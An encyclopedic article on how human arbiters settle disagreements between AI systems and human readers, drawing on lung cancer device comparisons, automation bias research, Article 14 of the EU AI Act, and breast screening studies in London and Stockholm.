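# Human arbitration of conflicting automated decisions

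## Why automated systems disagree and who decides

In human arbitration of conflicting automated decisions, a person or panel (the arbiter) settles a disputed case, where two sources have given different answers. The arbiter overrules a source by deciding against it. Both sources may be automated, as when two programs analyse one DNA sample, but often only one is, as when software and a radiologist disagree about a mammogram. Hospitals, forensic laboratories and examination boards use arbiters, and so do developers who have AI systems grade other AI systems. Researchers have studied how consistently arbiters decide and whether they favour one source, because an inconsistent arbiter can send one patient for a scan and an almost identical patient home.

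In May 2026, Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals and colleagues published a comparison in *Radiology* of seven commercial AI devices that search chest radiographs for lung cancer. Every device read the same 5,235 radiographs, one per patient, from adults whom primary care doctors had referred between July 2020 and February 2021. Seventy-two of the patients had a confirmed cancer that was visible on the image. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reported that sensitivity, the share of real cancers a device caught, ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, or 15 to 56 of the 72 cancers. Specificity, the share of patients without visible cancer whom a device correctly cleared, ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. Compared with the radiologists' reports, the devices produced between 10 and 2,039 additional false positives. Agreement among the seven devices, measured by Fleiss's kappa,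 was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* reported that different devices frequently flagged different patients.

One image, from an 86-year-old woman, showed a "Golden S" sign, an S-shaped outline that forms where part of a lung has collapsed around a mass. This sign strongly suggests cancer. Three devices found nothing. Another outlined the right area but labelled it segmental collapse, without indicating a possible tumour.

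*Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* measured conflicts among automated systems, and between each system and one human report, without anyone arbitrating them. The devices ran on stored images, and the radiologists had written their reports in ordinary practice. Deferring to the radiologist would not have been a safe default, because the reports identified 59.7% of the visible cancers, with a specificity of 98.6%. Three devices found more tumours than the reports did, and four found fewer. These results come from one hospital trust and one make of radiography system, and the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

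### Why systems built for one task diverge

Some disagreements arise because tools use different cut-offs. A typical device scores each image and flags it when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but produces more false alarms. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools on 1,707 radiographs and found that one was more sensitive to fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other was more specific for the same three findings. Different cut-offs would produce that pattern, but other causes could too. Hospitals can sometimes adjust the cut-off, and Andersen and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, thought a site might need to do so after installation to suit how common and how severe the disease is among its patients.

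Thresholds cannot explain everything in the Sheffield figures. Six of the seven devices supplied continuous scores, from which the researchers could calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a device scores a randomly chosen image with cancer above a randomly chosen image without it, and it does not depend on the threshold. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 and differed between the devices in nine of the fifteen pairs. The devices were ranking the patients differently, so adjusting the thresholds would not make them agree fully.

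People usually attribute the rest to training data, but the evidence is thin. The imaging company RT Medical suggests in a blog post that a model trained mainly on advanced cancers will tend to miss early ones, and that scanning equipment, patient demographics and how radiologists labelled the training images also matter. This is plausible, but it is a vendor's conjecture, and the Sheffield team did not compare the products' training sets.

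Systems can also disagree because they receive different inputs, although in Sheffield all seven devices received the same image. Two otherwise identical programs can produce different results if one also receives the patient's earlier films. Sometimes the systems are also designed to report slightly different things. The seven manufacturers used different lists of findings, which the researchers had to standardise before comparing the devices. All seven devices had an output for tumours, but only two had one for cancer. The most common cause of false positives was the erroneous detection of another abnormality (a median of 71% of them). An arbiter facing two conflicting labels may first have to work out whether the systems found different things in the image or used different terms for the same finding.

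Better engineering would remove some of these conflicts but not all of them, because equally accurate models can still give different answers about the same person. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity.

### Ways to settle a conflict

The method that takes the least effort is a fixed rule, which someone sets in advance and which leaves an arbiter no choice. For example, the rule might be that the radiologist's report stands, or that a patient goes for a scan if either source raises a flag. Fixed rules treat similar disputes the same way. But a rule that favours one source repeats all of that source's errors, and a rule that acts on either flag acts on every false alarm from either source.

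An organisation with several systems can take a vote or average their scores, which works to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. Researchers who analysed entries in an international competition for mammography software found that ensembles, which combine several models, had higher sensitivity while recall (calling women back for further tests) stayed low, according to AuntMinnie's *Algorithms from AI mammography challenge perform well*. With only two systems that answer yes or no, every disagreement produces a tied vote.

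Unlike a rule or an average, a human arbiter can go back to the evidence and consider facts that the sources never had, such as a patient's history. The decision depends heavily on what the arbiter sees. In blind arbitration, the arbiter does not know which source gave which answer, or does not see the answers at all. In open arbitration, the arbiter sees both answers and knows which source gave each, so their opinion of the software or of a colleague can influence the decision.

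The remaining option is to postpone the decision, either by reporting both answers or by holding the case until a better test is available. For a doubtful chest radiograph, the better test is a CT scan. If every false positive in Sheffield had led to a CT scan, the extra scans would have cost from £1,200 for the device with the fewest false positives to £244,000 for the device with the most.

### Automation bias and its opposite

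The most common worry in the literature about human arbiters is that they will simply follow the machine's recommendation. Research on this began in aviation. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois, spent much of the 1990s studying how people use automated aids in flight. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automated advice does not account for all of the errors.

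Mosier, Skitka and their co-authors later defined automation bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Errors of commission happen when someone acts on a wrong automated cue, as the pilots did. Errors of omission happen when someone misses a problem, such as a slow drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows, because the system raised no alert. Either kind counts as bias only if the person had usable evidence that the system was wrong, which excludes a pilot who follows a faulty instruction with no sign of the fault.

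Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. The strong form is more troubling for arbitration because the arbiter always has at least one piece of contrary evidence, the other source's answer, and so always has a reason to look again. Omission errors also take a different form in arbitration, where the arbiter dismisses a human reader's concern because the software did not flag anything. Maiter and colleagues had a similar concern about lung cancer. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, quotes them as saying that even experienced radiologists "may be reluctant to overrule AI device results" because of automation bias and concern about accountability. Their data could not test this because nobody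 in the study saw a device's output before writing a report.

Psychologists disagree about what causes automation bias. Skitka and colleagues attributed it mainly to people relying on the automated cue to avoid the work of checking. Others blame overtrust, a belief that the machine is more capable than it is. An organisation should make the evidence easier to check if the problem is effort, or tell people how often the system fails if the problem is overtrust.

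People also err in the other direction, by relying on automation too little. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the term disuse for neglecting automation that would have done better than the person. Later work, beginning with Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, described a related habit called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount or override it even when it outperforms human judgment. Source favouring is a wider term for siding with one source more often than its accuracy on disputed cases warrants. It covers errors in both directions, as well as an arbiter's preference for one machine over another. The ideal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

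### How good an arbiter has to be

Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions. System A is right 90% of the time, system B is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. In 100 typical cases, both are right in 72 (0.9 × 0.8), only A is right in 18 (0.9 × 0.2), only B is right in 8 (0.1 × 0.8), and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in 26 cases, and A is right in 18 of those, so A has about a 69% chance of being right when the two disagree.

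An arbiter who sees only the disputed cases cannot affect the other 74. If the arbiter gets a share *q* of the disputed cases right, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

72% + 26% × *q*.

Always siding with A gives 90% accuracy, and tossing a coin gives 85%. A perfect arbiter reaches 98%, because nobody reviews the two cases in which both systems made the same mistake. An arbiter does better than always following A only by being right in more than 69% of disputed cases. One who is right in 60% of them brings the total to 87.6%, which is worse than using A alone. A good general record does not guarantee a high *q*, because cases that divide two competent systems are probably harder than average. A doctor who is right about 95% of all radiographs may do a good deal worse on those.

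An auditor might count how often the arbiter sides with A. A perfect arbiter would do so in 18 of the 26 disputed cases, because A is right in 18 of them, so a 69% tally in A's favour is not a sign of bias. A higher tally is harder to interpret. An arbiter who sides with A in 22 cases, including all 18 in which A is right, makes four mistakes, all in A's favour. This is source favouring, yet total accuracy is 94%, four points better than A alone. An arbiter who can tell nothing from the evidence and chooses at random, siding with A 69% of the time, would appear balanced by this count, but total accuracy would be about 87%.

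So the auditor needs to know how often the arbiter accepts A when A is right and how often the arbiter rejects A when A is wrong, and both rates require knowing the right answer. A study described in AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* shows why the distinction matters in practice. Twenty thoracic radiologists and ten residents read radiographs from 60 patients with lung cancer and 60 without, and they were more susceptible to the suggestions of a high-performing AI. The study involved one AI advising one reader, with no second machine. The readers' greater susceptibility to a better adviser may be sensible, and is a fault only if they also follow that adviser more often when it is wrong.

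The example optimistically assumes that the systems make errors independently. Systems that learnt from similar images, or that process images of the same tumour behind the same rib, will tend to fail together. The next table keeps A at 90% and B at 80% and varies only how often both are wrong on the same case.

| Cases in 100 that both get wrong | Disputed cases | Share of disputed cases in which A is right | Total accuracy with a perfect arbiter | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
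|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 69% | 98% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 18 | 78% | 94% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 90% | 11.1% |

As the systems' errors coincide more, fewer disputes reach the arbiter, the arbiter must get a larger share of them right, and the best attainable result gets worse. In the bottom row, system A is right in every dispute, so an arbiter can only do harm. Agreement between the systems also becomes less reassuring, yet it usually lets a case through without human review.

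A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake the arbiter makes. If the same two systems, with independent errors, assess 10,000 patients of whom 140 have cancer (the 1.4% rate of visible cancer in Sheffield), they disagree about 2,600 patients, and only about 36 of those have the disease. An arbiter who cleared all 2,600 without looking at any images would be right 98.6% of the time, far above the 69% mark, but would miss about 36 cancers that one of the systems had caught. Studies of screening therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, along with positive predictive value, which in breast screening is the share of recalled women who have cancer. In Sheffield the equivalent figure, the share of flagged patients with visible cancer, ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%.

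### Measuring consistency

Consistency is how often the same case, or an equivalent one, gets the same decision. Researchers can measure it by giving one arbiter the same case again after an interval, or by giving several arbiters the same cases. Consistency differs from accuracy, since the rule "follow A" is perfectly consistent but wrong 10% of the time.

Counting matching decisions overstates consistency, since two people who both usually side with A will often match by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Imagine that two arbiters independently decide the same 100 disputed cases:

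| | Arbiter 2 sides with A | Arbiter 2 sides with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arbiter 1 sides with A** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Arbiter 1 sides with B** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They match in 60 + 15 = 75 cases, an observed agreement of 0.75. If each had kept the same overall proportions but decided at random, they would have matched on A in 0.70 × 0.75 of cases and on B in 0.30 × 0.25, which adds up to 0.60. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

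κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

The arbiters' agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect, which sounds much less reassuring than 75%. If each arbiter had sided with A half the time, the same 75 matches would have given a kappa of 0.5.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer is rare. If the two arbiters both chose A in 90 cases, split on the other 10 (five each way) and never both chose B, they would agree 90% of the time but have a kappa slightly below zero. Fleiss's kappa, which is used for more than two raters, has the same problem. Visible cancer was rare in Sheffield, but that probably doesn't entirely explain the figure of 0.24. Hall reports that Maiter and colleagues saw similar patterns among the 72 patients with visible cancer, and concluded that the variation came from the devices and not from the rarity of the disease. Even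 a high kappa would not have shown that the devices were right, since raters that make the same mistakes also agree.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings as well as AI in some regulated products. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

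For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If they disagree, no action follows, so no arbiter is needed. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can do serious damage. The article does not cover conflicts between two automated systems.

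None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were delayed. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared and the rest were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

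It is doubtful that making people aware of potential automation errors will help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported Skitka's view that pointing out such errors during training was the most immediate remedy, though she conceded there were no quick and easy answers. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency, the slackening of attention in people who monitor automation while busy with other tasks. They found it in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it.

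Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise legal objections in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They point out that the Act mentions automation bias but no other psychological bias, such as algorithm aversion. They also note that the company that provides the system has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, while the bias itself appears in the organisation that uses the system. They argue that enforcement would be hard because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many of the decisions the Act covers, nobody can know this.

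## AI as second reader in British breast screening

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman. The UK has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, so researchers are testing whether AI software could do the second reading. When the software and the first reader disagree, other readers from the screening service have to settle the disagreement.

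### How the NHS settles disagreements

*Breast screening*, the programme's current guidance on image reading, last updated in September 2024, makes double reading compulsory but leaves arbitration largely to each screening service. A service may use a single third reader or a small panel. Of the 46 English centres that supplied data between 2012 and 2014 for *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group.

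Services also choose which cases to arbitrate. Some arbitrate only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers want to recall goes straight to an assessment clinic. Others arbitrate every recall, even when the readers agree, often to bring down a high recall rate. These services use part of their arbiters' time to check agreed recalls, and their arbitration rates look high compared with those of services that arbitrate only disagreements.

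If neither reader flags anything, the woman normally gets the all-clear under either protocol. According to the guidance, arbiters can therefore raise specificity but not sensitivity.

Anyone who arbitrates alone or leads a panel should read at least 5,000 cases a year and work in assessment clinics, where they learn which recalls turned out to be cancer. Little research supports such rules. The 2016 *Arbitration guidance*, since withdrawn, was based on expert opinion. *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus* (2016), a scoping review of 26 papers, found little evidence on how best to resolve disagreements.

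### The Warren study

Most earlier studies of AI as a second reader simulated the arbiters' decisions, but in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues had people make them. They used mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 50,000 women, 25,000 from each of two London services. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI could not process, for example because of breast implants, and 44 with inadequate records, which left 45,602. Because the images were old, the researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, long enough to include the next round of screening.

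Every woman appeared in both arms of the study. The human arm used the decisions of the original first and second readers. In the AI arm, a system made by Google, which employed several of the study's authors, replaced the second reader. The system draws boxes around suspicious areas and recommends recall if any box scores above a threshold chosen for that centre. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every recall.

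The researchers collected new arbitration decisions instead of reusing those from 2016. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers made 8,732 decisions across the two arms, working in pairs that changed with the rota. Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and, if available, the one from the previous round. In the human arm, they then saw a transcript of both readers' notes, usually with a diagram of the suspicious area. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes at the same time. The arbitration was open, and the boxes came without scores or reasons. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 practice cases with the answers, and a short pilot.

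After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The sensitivities look low because the long follow-up included cancers found after the original screening. Of the 723 women with cancer, the original screening found 352. Another 136 had interval cancers, which were found through symptoms before the next screening, and 235 had next-round cancers, which were found at the next screening about three years later.

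Warren and colleagues aimed to show that the AI arm was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and it met that standard easily. Five points is a generous margin for specificity, because it would allow more than 2,200 extra needless recalls among the 44,879 women without cancer. The specificity result did not depend on such a wide margin, since the confidence interval ran from no difference to 0.6 points in the AI's favour.

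### Fewer readings, more arbitration

The AI halved the number of human readings among the women whose images it could process, but it increased the arbiters' work. The share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at centre 1 and from 11.3% to 13.8% at centre 2. Centre 2 had less room for an increase because it already arbitrated the case of every woman the first reader recalled.

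Part of the rise may reflect how people behave as second readers. At both centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and Hackney (2021), in *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units*, concluded that this kind of reading may bias decisions. A second reader who sees that a colleague found nothing may be less willing to flag a concern. The AI had no access to the first reader's opinion, so a human second reader might not have raised some of the new disputes.

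Warren and colleagues estimated that the AI would save 36% of reading time at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, however, their counts of readings and arbitrations give savings of only 33% and 34%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same AI, made the same assumption and estimated a saving of 32% across five services, after allowing for women whose images still needed two human readers. A saving of about a third is the safer estimate.

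The arbiters' workload also depends on the AI's threshold, which can go out of date. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at two London services in the winter of 2023–24 without letting it affect patient care. They had chosen the initial thresholds using data from around 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the AI still flagged 6.7% and 10.0%. Newer X-ray machines and changes in how the human readers behaved appeared to be part of the cause. Arbiters at a service with an outdated threshold would face a surge of disputes, and a flag from the AI would deserve less weight than before.

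### What happened to the AI's extra detections

Kelly and colleagues also tested the AI on its own in 115,973 women. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human readers, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. When they simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, the number of cancers flagged before arbitration rose by 18% to 20%, to 10.2 per 1,000 women.

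With real arbiters, most of that gain disappeared. Warren and colleagues found that the detection rate after arbitration was 7.8 per 1,000 in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that chance could explain. The next table shows what happened to the cancers at arbitration. "Before" means that at least one of the two sources recommended recall.

| | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
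|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the women with interval or next-round cancers, and the human arm had flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 remained in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, which reduced the AI arm's lead from 73 women to 10.

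The pairs overruled the AI's decision to recall 93 women who had cancer: 13 whose cancers the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. Letting all the overruled recalls stand would have added about 25 women without cancer for each additional woman with cancer, and raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. The AI arm actually recalled about four women without cancer for each one with it.

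The overall figures hide a sharp divide. The AI had marked about 332 of the cancers that the original screening found, and the pairs overruled it on only 4% of them. It had also marked about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and there they overruled it on 76%. They rejected its false recalls at almost the same rate, 74%. So the pairs were very good at recognising cancers that human readers had already found once, but they treated the AI's early warnings just like its false alarms. (These percentages cover all of the AI's recalls, including some at centre 1 that skipped arbitration because the first reader agreed.)

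### Why the pairs overruled correct recalls

The AI had often marked the wrong place. Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of the 84, none of the AI's boxes was on the cancer. A pair who looked at such a box and saw normal tissue were right about the box, and the AI's decision counts as correct only because the woman had a cancer elsewhere. In four women with more than one cancer, the AI had marked one and missed another. In 20 it had marked the cancer but also other areas, and in the remaining 24 it had marked only the cancer.

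Surplus marks may have distracted the pairs or made them doubt the AI. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. But a box in the wrong place also counts as a false box, so this comparison partly repeats the point about location. Surplus marks also cannot explain the 24 cases in which the only marks were on the cancer.

The pairs could consult earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. Radiologists find a suspicious area less worrying if it looked the same three years ago, so a pair could have had good reason to dismiss a mark that the AI had judged from a single set of images. The pairs' answers give this explanation only modest support. Among cases with earlier images, the pairs said these had changed their decision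 in 66% of the overruled cancers and 60% of all AI-arm cases.

The fourth possibility is that a box without an explanation did not persuade the pairs. They were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of arbitrated cases in the AI arm, though people who have just overruled a system are unlikely to rate it well. Of the 21 readers who replied to a later survey, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI, five trusted it more than that, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve complained that it flagged calcifications, which are small, usually harmless deposits of calcium, too often. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should show its confidence in each box and the type of abnormality it has found. This seems sensible, but they did not test it, and no pair arbitrated with a version of the AI that gave reasons.

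The study also cannot show whether the pairs would have been more likely to accept the same mark from a colleague. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial and a study in Strasbourg provide more evidence on that question.

### Whether overruling the AI was a mistake

All 93 decisions were wrong judged by outcome, because all of these women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. But the pairs had to decide from the images, and some of the cancers may not have been recognisable or may not have existed yet. Radiologists who review interval cancers distinguish those that a reader should have spotted from those that left minimal or no signs on the earlier mammogram. Hough and Taylor (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, reported that 41% of the 106 interval cancers they audited had appeared in the third year after screening, which is long enough for a tumour to grow from almost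 nothing.

The location data do not resolve this, because the specialists who marked each cancer knew that the woman had one. For interval and next-round cancers, they marked where the cancer would have been on the earlier image. A matching box from the AI therefore shows only that it marked the right spot, and a person might still have been unable to see anything there. In a fairer test, experts who did not know the outcomes would read these mammograms mixed with normal ones and decide which women they would recall.

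Chance is still a poor explanation for the interval cancers the AI flagged. Kelly and colleagues found that it marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases and the exact lesion in 58%. Random guessing would get the breast right about half the time and the lesion far less often. So the images probably contained some information about many of these cancers, even if the pairs could not see it.

The 24 cases in which the only marks were on the cancer are the most likely to have been real mistakes. Even in these cases, a study of old images cannot show what a recall would have achieved. An assessment clinic might have found the cancer years earlier, or it might have found nothing and sent the woman home reassured.

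The pairs also had no obvious way to separate those 24 from the 2,307 false recalls. Without scores on the boxes, a barely suspicious area looked the same as a highly suspicious one. Warren and colleagues mention the option of recalling women directly when the AI is very confident, which would be a fixed rule for a small group of cases. How many of the 93 it would save depends on how highly the AI had scored them.

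### Would another pair have decided the same way?

In the human arm, arbitration raised specificity from 93.6% to 96.4% at centre 1 and from 88.8% to 96.6% at centre 2, nearly closing the gap between them. Sensitivity after arbitration was also nearly the same, at 48.1% and 47.9%. This suggests that the choice of protocol may not decide how many women a service recalls.

Similar recall rates are weak evidence that two pairs would recall the same women, because each pair could recall four women in every hundred but choose a different four. In each arm, only one pair decided each case, so nobody can calculate how often two pairs with the same material would have agreed.

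The human arm allows one indirect check. Kelly and colleagues list centre 2 as already arbitrating every recall when these women attended. If so, the original arbiters must have recalled all 183 women whose cancers screening found there. The new pairs had notes from the same two readers and largely the same images, and they cleared 18 of the 183, or about 10%. Because the comparison includes only women the original arbiters recalled, it can show only changes from recall to clearance. The new pairs also knew that no patient was waiting for the result. Even so, 10% is a large share of women whose cancers screening had already found.

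Differences in local practice seem to affect average recall rates as little as they did in London. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021) carried out two national surveys covering 49 screening units and interviewed 21 professionals. In the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Hackney reported variation in every aspect of reading and arbitration. But across all 80 English units, she found that the mean recall rate did not differ by arbitration strategy or by the profession of the person who arbitrated or led the panel. Recall rates still varied a good deal between units, so something other than the formal protocol must account for much of the variation.

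Hackney and her colleagues recommended blind arbitration, with the readers kept anonymous. They also suggested that the NHS consider a central arbitration service, partly so that each arbiter would decide enough cases to allow a proper measurement of their performance. Such a service could also include the same case in two arbiters' lists to measure consistency directly.

Existing data from ordinary practice do not fill the gap. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the first and second readers on 83,265 sets of Scottish mammograms, but a third reader decided each dispute only once. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), an audit of a service in the English Midlands, covered 5,635 arbitrations of disagreements between human readers. The third reader sent 27% of the women for assessment, and 8.4% of those had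 cancer. Those figures are a useful baseline for disputes without AI, but they too come from a single decision on each case.

### The EDITH trial

Warren and colleagues' arbiters could not affect anyone's care. A much larger trial now under way, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), will put the same kind of decision into practice. It began recruiting in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.

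The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan to include 660,000 women and randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arms. In the first arm, two people read every mammogram as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader, as it did in the Warren study. In the third, AI first scores the mammograms by risk. One person then reads those with a low score and two people read those with a high score, and all readers know the AI's result. In every arm, human arbiters settle disagreements about recall.

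The third arm could produce a kind of conflict that the Warren study did not include. A case with a very high AI score always goes to arbitration, so the arbiters may have to decide about a woman in whom two human readers saw nothing suspicious. Those readers will already have known the AI's result, which makes their disagreement with it more deliberate.

The EDITH researchers will consider either AI arm a worthwhile improvement if it detects one more cancer per 1,000 women, and they will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Warren and colleagues' AI arm detected only about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 than their human arm. Replacing the second reader may therefore fall short of EDITH's target unless its arbiters uphold more of the AI's correct recalls or its AI systems provide stronger evidence for them. The result could well be different in EDITH, because it will use several AI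 products, one at each centre, and its readers will have months to get used to them.

The trial's secondary outcomes include the arbitration rate and how readers' behaviour varies with the AI product, its threshold and their own experience. None measures how often two arbiters agree about the same woman. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, and the figures for interval cancers will take about three years longer.

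## Whether radiologists side with the human or the AI

To tell whether arbiters favour the human or the AI, researchers need to see the same arbiters decide on flags from both. The ScreenTrustCAD trial, at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, allowed that comparison with real patients.

### The Stockholm panels

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which two radiologists and an AI system made by the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women between April 2021 and June 2022, without knowing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. These were whichever radiologists were free, so they had not necessarily read the images before. They saw the AI's overall score, as well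 as an outline and score for each suspicious area.

In 2025 the same team published an analysis in *Radiology* of how the panels treated each kind of flag. It used data from 54,991 women, of whom the panels recalled 1,348. The table combines the percentages in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* with the counts in Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The last column multiplies the recall rate by the positive predictive value.

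| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Positive predictive value | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| All three | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

In each of the first two rows, one reader flagged the examination and two cleared it. The Stockholm panels recalled women three times as often when the lone flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the AI, whereas a panel that gave every reader an equal vote would have treated the two rows alike. The panels found about half as many cancers per radiologist flag as per AI flag.

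The rows with more than one flag show the same imbalance more clearly. The panels responded more strongly to a second radiologist's support than to the AI's, even though the AI's support was the better indicator of cancer. When a second radiologist supported the first, the recall rate rose by about 43 percentage points, whether or not the AI had also flagged the examination. When the AI supported a radiologist, the rate rose by about 25 points. But the AI's support multiplied the number of cancers found per flag by about 20, compared with only about three for a second radiologist's support.

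The difference between flags raised only by the AI and those raised by only one radiologist is less certain, because it rests on 19 cancers for the AI and nine for the radiologists. A standard test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. Some of the AI's extra cancers were also in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never become dangerous. For invasive cancer alone, Diagnostic Imaging reports positive predictive values of 13% for AI-only recalls and 3.07% for recalls that began with one radiologist. These amount to about 11 and eight invasive cancers, or 0.6 and 0.4 per 100 flags. A flag from the AI alone was therefore probably at least as useful as one from a single radiologist, but the data do not show that it was twice as useful.

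### Why the gap does not prove source favouring

The difference between positive predictive values of 22% and 3.4% does not prove that the panels demanded stronger evidence from the AI. Both figures are averages over all the women recalled, and a panel's standard shows only in the borderline cases.

Suppose a panel recalls any woman whose chance of cancer seems higher than 2%, no matter who flagged her. Of 100 women flagged only by the AI, four have a 25% chance of cancer and 96 have a 0.1% chance. The panel recalls the four and expects to find one cancer. Of 100 women flagged only by a radiologist, 14 have a 3.5% chance and 86 have a 0.1% chance. The panel recalls the 14 and expects to find half a cancer. These invented numbers are close to the first two rows of the table, even though the panel in the example applies the same standard to both sources.

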